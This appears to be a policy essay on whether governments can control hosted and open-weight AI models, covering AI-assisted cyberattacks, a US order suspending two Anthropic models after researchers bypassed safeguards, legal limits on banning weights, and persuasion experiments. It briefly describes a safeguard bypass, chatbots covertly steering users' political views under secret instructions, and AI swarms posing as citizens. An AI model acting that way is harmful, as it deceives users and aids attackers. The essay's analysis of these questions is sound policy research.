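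Attacks on computers provide much more real-world evidence. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations defend their computers, published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which describes attacks it had seen since September. Martin (2026) summarises its findings in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks by people using "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs that let an AI model carry out an attack by itself. Security professionals originally built them to test their clients' defences. Attackers reportedly used the most prominent one, Artex, when they compromised the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

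The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses these attackers exploited. The AI works faster than a person, searches more thoroughly, learns immediately from its failures and costs little to run. It can now find within minutes a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The agency believed that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

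This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that published models have already put cyberattacks beyond a state's power to prevent. Governments don't need to find every copy of a model if keeping software up to date and closing unused accounts will stop the attack. But security agencies have recommended similar measures for decades, and many organisations still don't follow them. The harm therefore depends on how many of these organisations adopt them before an attacker finds the weakness. Governments can influence that with money, inspections and legal duties.

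The NCSC's sample probably also makes the problem look easier than it is. The NCSC describes the current frameworks as noisy, which makes them easy to detect, and warns that later ones may be stealthier. Its figures can't include attacks that nobody noticed. Some attacks it does know about may have involved AI without leaving any sign of it, particularly if the attacker used a model only to write code or plan the break-in.

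Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that, as of 3 November, experts had seen a surge in newly discovered software flaws but no matching rise in attacks that exploited them. Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. David Chismon, the agency's technology chief for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. On 1 December, the agency warned of another large advance. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had no deliberately planted flaw. If both were hosted models, and downloadable models continue to trail hosted ones in hacking by six or seven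 months, as they have recently, people will be able to download a model that can do the same by the middle of 2027. Good practice may then require fixing flaws within hours.

### Open models or resold access

The NCSC thinks attacks have become cheaper because attackers combine these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to a company's hosted model without permission. The agency does not separate the two, so its report does not show how much of the rise is due to published weights.

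The difference matters for the control claim because a company can close a reseller's accounts but cannot withdraw a downloaded model. If most of the attacks in late 2026 relied on resellers, the remedy would be to make AI companies check their customers more carefully, and stricter rules on publishing weights would do little.

Hosted models do help attackers. Anthropic studied how people had used its models for cyberattacks and found that people no longer need to be among the most technically sophisticated to work through every stage of an attack. For now, the best sign that a user is among the most dangerous is which techniques they ask about, but the company expects the software that users build around the model to become a better sign. Only hosted models leave the records that such research needs, so the public evidence will tend to make them look like the larger part of the problem whether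 or not they are.

Open-weight models are at least good enough for the kind of attacks the NCSC describes. Lawfare calls them extremely useful for coordinating the stages of an attack. It cites an independent evaluation in which Kimi K2.5 was competitive with the leading hosted models on structured hacking tasks, but worse at discovering and exploiting flaws. Attackers who look for old passwords and outdated software don't need to discover new flaws.

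Even if we knew which models attackers used, we wouldn't know how many attacks would still have happened without open models. Suppose 60 out of 100 attacks relied on downloaded models. If those models had never existed, some of the attackers would have bought resold access to closed models, and others would have worked by hand or given up. The number of attacks prevented could be anywhere from almost none to 60. Police who seize attackers' servers could help narrow this range by recording which model each framework used. Researchers could then check whether attackers switch to open models after a company closes a large batch of fraudulent accounts.

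### Whether small attacks would come first

None of this evidence helps much in estimating the risk of a rare disaster. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but that this did not prove they were safe. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 percent a year, three years would pass without one 97 percent of the time. Even if it were 30 percent a year, three years would pass without one about a third of the time.

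The blogger Scott Alexander thinks governments can wait for clearer evidence. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that people hate preparing for disasters but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, once one has begun, so campaigners should demand action in advance only where the first warning would come too late. He puts a takeover by superintelligent AI in that category, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. Criminal hacking, by contrast, might do billions of dollars of damage, but he expects governments to ban open-weight models long before the internet collapsed.

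He applies the same reasoning to biological attacks. Most bioterrorists have been very bad at it, and the median number of deaths in the attacks on Wikipedia's list of incidents not carried out by states is zero. Before AI makes such attacks a thousand times more effective, it will make them twice as effective. In his example, somebody who posts anthrax then kills two people instead of one, and the government panics and bans everything. (Alexander is neutral on open-weight models. He doubts that they can last, but he values the freedom they give people and wants their supporters to have a chance to prove him wrong.)

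Alexander himself raises the best objection, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack while AI makes attacks only slightly more deadly. He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone should be enough to alarm people.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much depends on that reply. Suppose AI doubles the effectiveness of an attack every six months. Attacks would then go from twice as effective to about a thousand times as effective in four and a half years. If someone attempts an attack once every five years on average, there is about a 41 percent chance that nobody tries during that period, in which case a catastrophe would be the first warning. With a doubling every three months, the chance rises to 64 percent. If AI also made attempts five times as frequent, the chance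 of no earlier attempt would fall to about 1 percent in the slower case and 11 percent in the faster one. The fivefold increase is a guess, and the trials with novices did not measure whether AI makes anyone more likely to try.

His fallback argument, that hacking will give enough warning, is weaker. A wave of cyberattacks might persuade a government to restrict models that are good at hacking but not those that are good at biology. Governments might also miss the warning, because investigators may never learn that an attacker used a downloaded model.

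Alexander's argument also depends on a ban working once a government has imposed it. A ban could stop companies in that country from publishing the next model, but it could not withdraw the one the first attacker used, or any better ones published while politicians were debating. Waiting for a small attack is therefore safe only if the models people have downloaded by then can't help someone carry out a much larger attack.

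## What happened when governments tried to control hosted and published models

Alexander expects governments to move fast once AI models do visible harm. In the summer of 2026 the American government objected to a hosted model and then, about five weeks later, to an open-weight one. Users lost access to the hosted model the day the government objected to it. By mid-October the government had carried out none of its main threats against the open-weight model.

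### The order that switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations, which used it to find flaws in their own software. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws.

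On the afternoon of 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign person could access either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

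On 26 June, a second letter let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American companies and federal agencies. Bove (2026) puts their number at over 100 in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fortune (2026) reported that this letter did not change the restrictions on Fable. The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

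Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had since trained a new classifier, a small AI program that checks requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick reports of serious ways around their safeguards, and computing power for official tests. Anthropic could not have added the classifier to downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

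The government got what it asked for, but it is much less clear that the order made anyone safer. Anthropic gave the same code to eight older or weaker models, and all of them could write the same demonstration of an attack that Fable had written. One of them was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's series of open-weight models. Anthropic had an interest in that result, and officials may have feared that the technique would open up more of Fable's abilities. But if Anthropic is right, the government took away a hosted model for doing something that a downloadable model could also do.

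The order's legal basis was also weak. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had never before treated access to an AI model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Anthropic also disagreed with the order but obeyed it at once.

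The June order should worry anyone who fears an overly powerful state. Officials who can withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people with one letter, without explaining their evidence in detail, could use the same power against a company for political reasons. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, though nothing in the public record shows that the June order was a reprisal. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

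The order also gave governments and companies outside the United States a practical reason to prefer open-weight models, which Washington could not switch off. Shares in Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM series, rose by more than 30 percent the following Monday, after it released a new version. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) quotes the company as saying that frontier AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment".

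### The response to Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. On 20 July, a week before the weights came out, the news site Axios reported that the US administration was considering restrictions on Chinese models, partly because of cybersecurity. One option, according to Notebookcheck, was to put Moonshot on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply.

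On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable by training K3 on Fable's answers. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible if the government confirmed theft, according to Caixin Global. A White House official also said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, which Nvidia's chief executive disputed (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*).

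The dates make it unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly by copying Fable. Fable was available for about three days in June and again from 1 July, so the public could use it for roughly 18 days before Moonshot announced K3. That is enough time to collect Fable's answers for the last stage of training, when a fairly small amount of text can change a model a good deal, but too little to collect answers and train a huge model on them from scratch. Moonshot could have learned from older Claude models over a much longer period.

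American industry mostly took the side of open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed Microsoft's letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They accepted that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they opposed a ban because defenders need models as good as the attackers'. They also called distillation a normal technique and wanted narrower laws against unlawful copying. The letter began with 25 signatories and had 132 four days later, including Google and OpenAI. Many of the signatories sell chips, rent out servers or build products on free models, so they also had a financial interest.

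Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with much of it but denied that publishing weights inherently makes security easier. He warned that China could use a lead in AI for military advantage or domestic repression. He asked for tighter limits on chip exports, stronger action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for frontier models. He did not ask for a ban on open weights, even though his company would gain from one.

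China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations. It said that the United States has no evidence and that American companies distil Chinese models too, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The ministry argued that the charge is doubtful because the American companies themselves object to sanctions and because so little time passes between the release of American and Chinese models.

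By 24 July Kratsios was publicly defending open models, which was closer to his usual position. A year earlier, Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) had reported that he wanted America to export open-weight models instead of restricting them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by 15 October the government had not put any Chinese company on the Entity List for distillation. Anthropic had meanwhile made its models harder to copy, for instance by stopping users from altering earlier parts of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning. The U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026) proposed action against foreign companies that copy closed models on a large scale. Moonshot published the weights of its next model, K3.1 Pro, on 4 November.

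### How far the two cases can be compared

The two cases are consistent with the view that governments can control hosted models but not published ones, but they can also be explained more simply by the American government's ability to give orders to American companies.

K3 provides some evidence for the simpler explanation. The US government could not switch it off even in its first eleven days, when it was a hosted model and nobody outside Moonshot had the weights.

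| Developer | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| American | Fable 5 and Mythos 5: off within hours | The government has not tried |
| Chinese | Kimi K3, 16–27 July: threats only | Kimi K3 after 27 July: threats only |

The case with no examples so far would be the most informative. Suppose an American company were about to publish a model that officials considered too dangerous. If the Commerce Department sent the company a letter like the one Anthropic received, and the company obeyed, that would show that a democracy can control an open-weight model until it is published. If the company published anyway and a court supported it, that would show that the law was what prevented control.

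Officials also had different complaints about the two models. They worried that people would misuse Fable, but they mainly accused Moonshot of theft, and punishing theft need not involve taking the model away from everyone who has a copy. A large part of the American technology industry defended open weights within days, while Anthropic's competitors had little reason to defend Fable. With only one case of each kind, much of the difference in outcome could be due to chance, even if the cases matched in every other way.

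### Legal obstacles to banning a published file

An American ban on downloading K3 would face at least three legal obstacles.

American export rules generally don't cover published software that anyone can obtain. In January 2025 the Biden administration began to control the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the Commerce Department as saying that, for the time being, the benefits of letting people publish weights outweighed the risks. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped the whole rule. The department wrote the exemption for published software and could narrow it, but export rules apply to what leaves the country or reaches foreigners, and an American who downloads K3 is importing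 it. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would restrict what Americans could supply to the company, but would not make it illegal for them to download the models it publishes.

US economic sanctions can cover imports and mostly rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency. In 1988 and 1994 Congress amended the law so that presidents could not use it to block "informational materials", such as books, films and recordings, in any format. In 2020 two federal judges blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban the video app TikTok, partly because of this exemption. It is unsettled whether model weights count as informational materials. Like a recording, they are a finished work that people copy and pass on, but they are mostly used as a tool.

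Commentators also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects model weights. In *Bernstein*, the court protected source code because programmers use it to express ideas to one another. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are different because they mainly work as instructions to a machine. Lawfare has also published the opposite view, that language models can claim the strongest protection because they are models of expression. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but would still treat an official restriction on releasing open models as a prior restraint. A ban on a foreign model might also infringe the rights of Americans who want to read its output. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the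 post office before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad.

Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include free-speech protections, whether or not courts require them. This seems sensible, and the objections in *Bernstein* did not rule out a licensing law with such protections.

The second attempt to ban TikTok shows that these obstacles can be overcome. In 2024 Congress passed a law that forbade app stores and hosting companies from distributing the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The exemption in the emergency-powers law did not apply to this new statute. The Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in January 2025, largely because the app collected data on Americans. A downloaded model running on someone's own computer need not send any data to China, so a similar law about K3 would need a different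 justification. Although the government now had the legal power to ban TikTok, President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement while he looked for a buyer.

Even a lawful ban would be hard to apply to copies. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* calls an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. K3's files fit on an ordinary hard disk that people can mail to one another, and finding them would mean searching many private computers.

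### Where a government can still intervene

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A government could act on chips, rented computing, hosting companies, download sites or business users. Who is affected depends a lot on which of these it chooses.

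Chip controls can slow the development of the next model but do nothing about models that already exist. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party says that China still can't make frontier AI chips at the scale or quality it wants, and therefore depends on foreign cloud computing. It also admits that gaps in American policy and enforcement have wasted much of this advantage. If the White House is right that Moonshot used banned chips, K3 is an example. Stout would abandon export controls that miss their aims and impose serious costs on American companies. But a control that only delays a rival could still be worth having if governments use the delay to improve their defences.

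One of those gaps was that Chinese companies could use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting computing power abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule seems to avoid part of the legal problem with the Fable order because it requires a licence for the chips, which the Commerce Department has long controlled.

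The Business Times (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. If each new model still arrived 64 days behind the frontier, as K3.1 Pro did, and nobody else published a better one in between, going from six months between releases to twelve would raise the average lag from about five months to about eight. The real effect could be larger, because less computing power would probably put each model further behind at release, or smaller, because other developers would publish better models in between. The rule is too recent to judge by its results.

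Governments can best reach ordinary users of the largest models through hosting companies, since most people can't run K3 at home. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, says that the administration was reportedly considering an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such an order would push customers towards other models or hosts abroad. A milder rule could let the companies keep hosting K3 but require them to check who their customers are and cut off those who attack computers. The government would then have some of the powers over hosted copies of K3 that it has over Fable, without needing Moonshot's cooperation.

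Download sites give governments less control, because delisting a model mainly stops casual users. Hugging Face has American offices and would have to obey a valid order, but Chinese sites would still offer the model.

Governments have done the most at the last chokepoint, their own offices. Sharma finds that every restriction Congress has enacted on these models works through government purchasing. The annual defence bill of December 2025, for instance, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Governments can also influence banks, hospitals and contractors, which must satisfy regulators. These rules protect official data from models that may contain hidden faults, but they do not stop criminals from using the models.

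A government that used all five of these controls could delay open-weight models, make them harder to rent anonymously and reduce their use in business, but the controls would not affect anyone who already runs such a model privately.

### Rules that apply when a company releases a model

The European Union's AI Act applies lighter rules to less capable open models. The provider of a free and open-source model need not write the technical documentation that other providers must give to regulators and to companies that build on the model. It must still respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not it publishes the weights.

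California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes no exception for open models. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new frontier model before or when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, but it can't block a release.

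Because of the thresholds, California's rules might not cover K3, one of the most capable open-weight models in the world. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for every active weight and every token. K3 uses 104 billion weights at a time, so its basic training would pass the European threshold at about 16 trillion tokens and the Californian one at about 160 trillion. Alibaba said in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion. If K3 was trained on a similar amount, it would come under the stricter European rules but not the Californian ones, unless the later stages of its training used an enormous amount of computing. Moonshot's annual revenue was also running at only about $300 million in June, according to Caixin Global.

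Even the European rules depend on Moonshot's willingness to comply. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so on June's figures Moonshot would risk about €15 million. A company that wants European customers might well comply or pay the fine, but one that only posts files from Beijing could ignore the demand. The Commission would then have to put pressure on European hosts instead.

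American federal law has no equivalent yet. In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws, which might include SB 53. The negotiators had not published a text by 14 September and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

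The bill's effect on open-weight models would depend largely on how it defined "most advanced". If it meant the best models at any given time, a company could publish a model six months behind the frontier without review, however dangerous it was. If it meant a fixed level of ability, the law would cover open-weight models once they reached that level. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* makes a good case for covering them. It argues against banning open models, but also against exempting them from duties to reduce foreseeable risks.

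Meanwhile, the administration has been making informal arrangements. In June another AI developer showed the government its new models before release and, at the government's request, gave them first to a small group of partners. By October the administration had a framework for reviewing models that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Secret rules may work well enough with a few large companies that want good relations with officials. But a university or start-up can't use them to find out whether it may publish a model, and voters can't judge them.

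### Whether autocracies are better placed

China's government has far more freedom to restrict AI than any democracy, and Chinese courts are unlikely to rule that its restrictions violate free speech. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". Companies must register many of these services and have their security assessed before launch. Under a technical standard, they should check that a model refuses at least 95 percent of the questions on a list of forbidden topics. China also blocks Hugging Face, though developers there can use copies of the site.

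Publication weakens these controls too. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions that Chinese censors forbid, and published the result. Anyone in China who got hold of that version could run it in private. The Communist Party can't recall those copies, but as with internet censorship, it can probably keep most people from using them.

Unlike Washington, Beijing can tell Moonshot not to publish. According to Trivium China, the Financial Times reported in July that Chinese regulators were discussing tighter controls on sending model weights abroad. Draft export controls covering 23 AI technologies followed on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they exempt technology already public through open-source releases and offer simplified licences for other open-source exports. These terms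 are lenient, but officials could still refuse a simplified licence.

| What a government might want to do | United States | China | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop its own companies publishing a model | Perhaps, subject to the courts | Yes | Law |
| Stop the other country's companies publishing one | Only by slowing them down | Only by slowing them down | Borders |
| Keep people from downloading a foreign model | Legally doubtful, and many would evade it | Partly, by blocking sites | Law and enforcement |
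| Recall a model after publication | No | No | Technology |

Democracy is the obstacle in parts of the first and third rows. American courts could delay or overturn an order that nobody could challenge in China. This is a disadvantage when a government has only days to act, but it is easy to exaggerate. With the Fable order, Commerce officials acted within three days of the model's release, on doubtful authority, and the company obeyed. The second and fourth rows have little to do with democracy. Russia, an autocracy, could not have stopped Moonshot any more than the United States could, and China can't recall a dangerous model that an American company has published.

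Governments have also often been unwilling to act, which is easy to mistake for being unable to. In June 2026 Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) reported that a government committee had approved new Chinese entries for the Entity List, but that the administration had not published them while it weighed the risks to trade. It had added nothing to the list since October 2025, the longest pause in over a decade. Officials could have listed Moonshot or made hosting companies liable for K3, but they did neither. Their inaction is poor evidence that either measure would fail.

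Unwillingness to control models is hard to separate completely from inability, because governments sometimes don't try when they expect to fail. They also have good reasons to hold back. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would hardly slow China and would send the rest of the world to Chinese models. A defender of the control claim could reply that unwillingness is itself a weakness of democracy, because 132 companies can organise against a rule within days while the people it would protect don't yet know who they are. This reply has some merit, but China has no free elections or independent lobby groups, and its government has also let companies publish their best models because doing so wins them customers and influence abroad.

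Sharma thinks this influence comes from being the supplier everyone must return to for the next release. If so, Beijing may have less reason to allow publication once enough countries depend on Chinese models, and it could then withhold the best ones. That would roughly double the lag of open-weight models and give democracies more time to prepare for each new danger, but the extra time would depend on a decision in Beijing that their voters had no part in.

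## Studies of elections, public debate and public offices under cheap AI

Even if Beijing withheld the best new models, people could still use those already published to write fluent political argument for almost nothing. That could damage a democracy without any attack or disaster if it swung elections or overwhelmed public offices with paperwork. Researchers have tested AI's power to persuade in very large experiments, but they know much less about its effects on real elections and public offices. Whether democracies can control these harms also depends on whether published weights cause them or people could do the same with a company's chatbot.

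### How far a conversation changes minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these experiments, had 76,977 British adults talk to AI models about politics. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, then rated the statement again. On average, the AI moved them by 9.4 points compared with people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 if they initially disagreed. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained.

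The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Giving it details about the person it was talking to added less than half a percentage point, which should reassure people who feared messages tailored to each voter. But the most persuasive methods also tended to make the models less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Lying itself didn't seem to help, since telling a model to make things up made it no more persuasive.

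It is harder to change which candidate people support. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe experiments by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 2 or 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that lasted a month. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point. According to 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections*, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters by 1.5. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. In The Star's *Studies* (2025), David Rand, a senior author of both projects, says that roughly one in ten people there changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in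 25 in the United States.

AI can also persuade people better than expert debaters can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading hosted models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had three weeks' notice, paid preparation time and cash prizes, but the AI shifted people's views by 4.6 points more. This advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen to almost nothing. A campaign would therefore do best to talk to voters just before they vote, and its opponents will be doing the same.

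### Small open models and large hosted ones

A model's size matters less for persuasion than for most skills. In the 2025 experiments, models trained with ten times as much computing were about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by more than that.

| Model | Type | Points moved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Open-weight | About 6 |
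| The same, with a second model choosing its replies | Open-weight, with a hosted helper | About 9 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | Hosted | 8.6 |
| Grok 3 | Hosted | 9.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | Hosted | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | Hosted | 11.8 |

The researchers made the small Llama model, which can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. They trained a second model to predict which reply would do most to change someone's mind. At each turn, Llama wrote at least 12 replies and the second model picked one.

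The result is a little less alarming than it sounds, because the second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations. Someone who wanted to avoid OpenAI would have to build the second model from open weights and collect the conversations themselves. A government or a rich party could do that, but a lone activist would find it difficult.

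A more recent experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), compared the persuasiveness of an open-weight model and a hosted one. Participants argued with a chatbot about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, moved their views by 0.56 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's answer lies from the average). The hosted model, Claude Sonnet 5, moved them by 0.82. Claude may be more persuasive, but the margins of error overlap and both effects are large.

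People who want a persuasive model don't need a frontier model, so a lag of a few months behind the frontier gives little protection. A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer cut off a propagandist. Publishing also weakens the company's power to decide which causes the model will argue for, which worries Hackenburg and colleagues.

### When nobody arranges the conversation

These experiments measured what happens once someone is already discussing politics with a machine, usually for pay. Velez and colleagues also tested the effects of a chatbot that people use as they please. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into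 the conversation.

The hidden campaign moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about one percentage point of support for a payment of $1,500 a month. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had a single open argument about basic income at the end, which moved their opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The secret instructions had little effect, partly because the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, 40 percent of the group never encountered basic income. Among those who did encounter the argument, views moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations. Users in this group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less inclined to keep using it, so a company that tried this might lose customers.

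How much a chatbot can shift an election depends heavily on how many voters it reaches. Suppose a party gets 2 percent of a million voters to have a real argument with its chatbot on the eve of an election, and one in 25 of them switches to that party from its opponent. The party gains 800 votes and its opponent loses 800, which changes the margin by 0.16 percentage points. If the conversations happened a month earlier and only a third of the effect lasted, the change would be about 0.05 points. A shift that small would rarely decide an election, although a margin of 537 votes in Florida decided the American presidency in 2000.

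The field experiment covered one fairly obscure issue, using a chatbot that people had known for only a month. AI companions may be more persuasive, because people give more weight to the opinions of someone they like and trust. A company that bought a companion app could change the companion's instructions after users had become attached to it. This is hard to test both realistically and ethically.

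Outsiders can at least audit a popular hosted chatbot by asking it the same questions every week and watching for changes, but they can't do that with a private copy of an open-weight model that contacts voters under a false name.

### Elections from 2024 to 2026

Studies of AI in the 2024 elections found much less cause for alarm than the World Economic Forum had seen that January, when it ranked misinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Countries with about half the world's people held elections that year. The Alan Turing Institute in London identified 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections, and found no sign that they had changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 political uses of AI from elections around the world. Half were not meant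 to deceive anyone, and people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

Counts of viral fakes miss what people send each other privately, and nobody can rerun an election without AI to compare the results. These studies can therefore rule out an obvious disaster, but not a shift of half a percentage point in the vote, which could decide a close race.

The best-known American case involved a hosted tool. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a phone call that used a copy of Joe Biden's voice to urge them not to vote in the primary. A magician who made the recording told NBC News that it took him less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. ElevenLabs, whose software he used, suspended the account, and regulators fined the political consultant behind the call $6 million. If he had used a downloaded voice model, there would have been no account to suspend,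 but investigators could still have traced the calls through the telephone companies.

Before the 2026 midterms, voters seldom asked chatbots about the election. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September. About 0.5 percent were about elections or voting, and only 0.01 percent asked for advice on how to vote. On the researchers' own platform, about 0.7 percent of conversations concerned the midterms. But if 20 million Americans each had ten conversations in a week, even 0.01 percent would be 20,000 requests for advice. These figures don't measure whether the answers changed anyone's vote.

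Campaigns also copy one another. If AI gives one party an advantage, its rivals will probably have the same tools by the next election, and sooner if the model is free to download. But citizens don't necessarily benefit when every party is equally able to flood them with dubious claims.

### Forecasts about AI swarms

More worryingly, AI could pose as other citizens. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in Science in 2026) describes groups of AI agents that keep their own identities and memories, pursue a shared goal, and adjust what they write as people respond. One person could run thousands of these agents across several platforms. Because people judge what is reasonable partly by what others seem to think, the agents could make a fringe opinion look like common sense. They could also harass journalists until they gave up, or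 fill the web with text for future models to learn from.

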